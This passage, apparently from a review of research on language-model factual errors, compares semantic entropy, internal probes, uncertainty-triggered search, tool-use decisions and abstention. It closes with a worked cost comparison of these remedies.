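SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03

If the model answered Oslo nine times and Copenhagen once, semantic entropy would be about 0.33. If it answered Oslo all ten times, semantic entropy would be zero, the lowest possible score, even though the right answer is Uppsala.

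Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy calculated from the exact wording scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70.

Semantic entropy catches errors that change from one sample to the next, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes answers KRAS G12D. They attribute such errors to a lack of knowledge, but a model that sometimes gives the right answer may have stored the fact and recall it unreliably. High semantic entropy is therefore a reason to distrust an answer, but it doesn't show whether the model needs a document or just more thinking.

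The method can also group answers incorrectly. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service answered "1998" on one attempt and "1 October 1998" on others. The method counted these as different answers and flagged a correct one. The signal may also weaken after the first error in a long answer, as Chakrabarti found.

### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors in which a model's main answer and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. Semantic entropy scored 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, no better than chance, and 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. The definition of these errors nearly guarantees this result, since answers that all agree have an entropy of zero. Other methods also did worse on them, which is more informative. A probe of the model's internal activity scored 0.75 to 0.86 on these errors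 and 0.86 to 0.96 on the rest.

On a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many errors that repeated across samples. A larger model's errors are therefore more likely to be ones that resampling can't reveal.

Using a second model, which is a form of external correction, can help. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B had repeated one. When Tan and colleagues combined the probe with one trained on a second model's activity, the score on repeated errors rose to between 0.81 and 0.93.

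Some confident errors concern facts the model knows. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) used the six-answer test described earlier to find questions that a model could answer reliably. They then asked those questions again, introduced by either a child's request for help with a school project or the story about the weak student. They measured the model's certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy. They counted an answer as certain if the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

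Between 10% and 40% of the errors counted as certain. The threshold for "certain" could be low, and in one test of Mistral 7B it was a first-token probability of only 50%. The instruction-tuned version provides stronger evidence of confident errors, since about 20% of its errors in that test had a probability of at least 90%. The confident errors also overlapped between the two introductions much more than randomly chosen errors did, so they weren't just noise.

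Semantic entropy misses these errors because every sample follows the same introduction. The model had answered each of these questions correctly six times without the introduction, so asking again in a new session without it would reveal a disagreement. A consistency check should vary the context as well as the random sampling, although a system can't always tell which part of the context to leave out.

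### Knowledge and certainty

*HACK* sorts errors by whether the model knows the fact and how certain it is of its answer. The table lists the paper's four types and the remedy that the earlier experiments suggest for each.

| | Low certainty | High certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the fact | Hesitation: think longer or ask again | Certainty misalignment: ask in a different context |
| Model doesn't know the fact | Informed hedging: search or abstain | Uninformed guess: search, although the model seems sure |

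With prompts designed to resemble ordinary requests, three base models gave wrong answers to about 4–11% of the questions they had the knowledge to answer. Across base and instruction-tuned models, 9–43% of such errors were made with certainty. Multiplying the upper ends of the two ranges gives about 5% of those questions, so confident errors on them are uncommon but not negligible.

The researchers checked the division between errors about known and unknown facts by shifting the models' internal activity towards the pattern for right answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13–21% of errors about known facts and 5–7% of errors about unknown facts. The difference supports the division, though the known questions were by definition ones the models could answer under another prompt.

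The researchers also tested ways of getting models to abstain instead of answering wrongly. Methods based on certainty worked well overall but much less well on confident errors about known facts. A probe trained with extra examples of those errors did 1–5% better.

In practice, a system can measure how certain the model is, but not whether the model knows the fact. Internal signals help only to a limited extent, as the earlier results from the three-way classifier and the probe of Gemma's corrections showed.

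### Searching only when the model is unsure

Many systems search when the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. One method, FLARE, does this while the model is writing. If a token's probability falls too low, FLARE searches and has the model rewrite the text. Rowen searches when a model's answers in English and Chinese differ, or when two models give different answers.

Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, compared 35 methods using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets. The table shows accuracy on four of the datasets. The "when unsure" rule uses the model's uncertainty at the least certain token of its first answer.

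| Question set | Never search | Always search | Search when unsure | Searches per question when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 65.0% | 0.22 |
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 50.6% | 0.73 |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 1.00 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% | 0.99 |

On TriviaQA, where the model knew most of the answers, searching only when it was unsure avoided 78% of the searches and was 4 points more accurate than always searching. It got only seven more questions right than never searching, which could be chance. On SQuAD and HotpotQA, the same rule led to a search almost every time.

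Deciding whether to search can take more computation than searching. Rowen scored 65.6% on TriviaQA, about the same as the simple rule, but needed roughly 29 model calls and seven searches per question. Thinking also takes computation. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* that a search costs as much as generating 500 tokens, and that reading a token costs a quarter as much as generating one. By that estimate, a search that returns 2,000 tokens of text costs the same as 1,000 tokens of thinking. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled the cost per correct response but increased accuracy on answerable questions only from 74.1% to 74.6%.

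Rules based on uncertainty can also miss facts that have changed since training, because a model may be sure of an answer that used to be right. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested such questions in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*. GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% correctly without search and 70.1% with it, so for subjects such as sports results and market prices, it makes sense to search however confident the model seems. Even with search, the main cause of the remaining errors in the two best systems was conflicting information, which misled the models even when they had the evidence they needed.

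### How well models judge when to search

An agent with a search tool usually decides for itself when to use it. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this decision in four small open models. The models first answered each of 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability, ten times without tools. If any of a model's ten answers to a question was wrong, the researchers counted that question as needing a search for that model. The rates below are calculated from their published counts.

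| Model | Searched when it needed to | Searched when it didn't need to |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26% | 17% |

All four models failed to search on more than half of the questions that needed it. The definition of need is strict, and a model that is right nine times out of ten still counts as needing a search. Some of these omissions therefore did little harm. Even so, Qwen3-4B searched nearly as often when it didn't need to as when it did.

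The models' internal activity may be a better guide to whether they need a tool than their decisions are. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model would fail a task without tools. It scored between 0.89 and 0.96 in six open models. They used the probe to choose the opening words of the model's reply, such as "I need to use a tool for this question". This cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by only 1.7%. Instructions to use tools sparingly were less selective, discouraging useful calls as well as unnecessary ones.

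The probe's task was easier than judging real obscure facts, because the hard factual questions were about invented people and events. Cheng and colleagues' probes did worse on TruthfulQA than on arithmetic.

Some stronger or specially trained models are better at deciding when to search. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), GPT-5 looked up about 95% of the references it had to write. Of the 49 it didn't look up, 48 were for popular papers, and it got 85% of the details in the 49 right. *Thinker* (2025) trained an agent to skip unnecessary searches, which reduced its queries by 16–18%. The researchers judged 97–98% of the skips correct, but they counted a skip as correct whenever the final answer was right. *KbSD* (2026) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter agent to recognise the limits of its knowledge cut its unreliability rate from 58% to 41%,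 although the agent could still search for facts it knew.

Access to search can make a model less likely to abstain, as retrieved passages did in Joren and colleagues' experiments. Xie and colleagues tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the average rate of correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, whose rate dropped from 61% to 28%. The average drop among the other eight was about 2.5 percentage points.

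Search can also make a model's stated confidence less useful for deciding when to stop searching. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model without search to the same model trained to use search. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 15.5% to 43.1% with search, but the model's average confidence in its wrong answers also rose, from 88% to 95%.

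Thinking without search can also make models less likely to abstain when they should. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), turning on thinking in 13 models lowered the rate of correct abstention by 14 percentage points and raised accuracy on answerable questions by only 1.1 points. In many of the cases where the models stopped abstaining, they claimed instead that the question rested on a false premise.

A search can also lead a model to abandon a right answer. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports that four recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, abandoned 33–40% of their right answers when an unreliable search tool pointed to a different one. The test used only 90 questions, so the exact rates are uncertain.

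### A worked comparison of the remedies

The best remedy depends on the cause of the errors and the cost of each option. In one case from the 2024 study by Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, an instruction to be accurate repaired 27.4% of errors about known facts and 1.6% of errors about unknown ones. The example below applies those rates to 100 errors. If 20 of the errors concern known facts, the model repairs about 7:

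20 × 0.274 + 80 × 0.016 ≈ 7

If 80 of them do, it repairs about 22:

80 × 0.274 + 20 × 0.016 ≈ 22

The two shares of known facts are assumptions, and so are the other figures:

- The model gives 400 answers, of which 300 are right and 100 wrong.
- Correction by the model alone spoils 2% of the right answers.
- A search repairs 70% of wrong answers, whatever their cause, and spoils 5% of right ones.
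- A rule based on uncertainty flags 60 of the wrong answers and 40 of the right ones, and the system searches only for those.

| Remedy | Repaired | Spoiled | Net gain | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, 20% of errors about known facts | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Model alone, 80% of errors about known facts | 22 | 6 | 16 | 0 |
| Search when unsure | 42 | 2 | 40 | 100 |
| Search every time | 70 | 15 | 55 | 400 |

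Searching every time yields 15 more right answers than searching only when the model's confidence is low, but it takes 300 more searches, or 20 for each additional right answer. Searching selectively is better if a right answer is worth less than 20 searches.

Selective search gives 39 more right answers than the model alone if 20% of the errors concern known facts, and 24 more if 80% do. That is one extra right answer for every 2.6 searches in the first case and every 4.2 in the second. The model alone is therefore the best choice only when a right answer is worth very little compared with a search, but the gap narrows as the share of errors about known facts rises.

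Poor search results change the ranking. If searching spoils 20% of right answers instead of 5%, searching every time gains only 10 right answers, while selective search gains 34. When 80% of the errors concern facts the model knows, the model alone gains 16, so it beats searching every time even if searches are free. But if the model's own corrections spoil 8% of right answers, it loses 24 and repairs at most 22, which leaves fewer right answers than before.

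How well thinking works also depends on the type of known fact. The 27.4% rate comes from facts the model could state reliably under another prompt. Thinking may work much better for facts that a model has stored but can't recall directly. In the WikiProfile test, it recovered about 64% of such facts for GPT-5. At that rate, thinking would repair about 51 of 80 recall failures, more than selective search repairs in the example. Thinking might also change more than 2% of the right answers to wrong ones, as it did in the Qwen3 models on TriviaQA.

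Abstaining becomes worthwhile when wrong answers are costly. If the system abstained on the 100 flagged answers instead of searching, it would remove 60 wrong answers but lose 40 right ones. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns none, and a wrong answer loses p points. Ignoring the cost of searches, the change in score is:

Abstain: 60p − 40

Search: 40 × (1 + p)

Abstaining scores higher only if p is more than 4. A system can also search first and abstain if the evidence doesn't settle the question.
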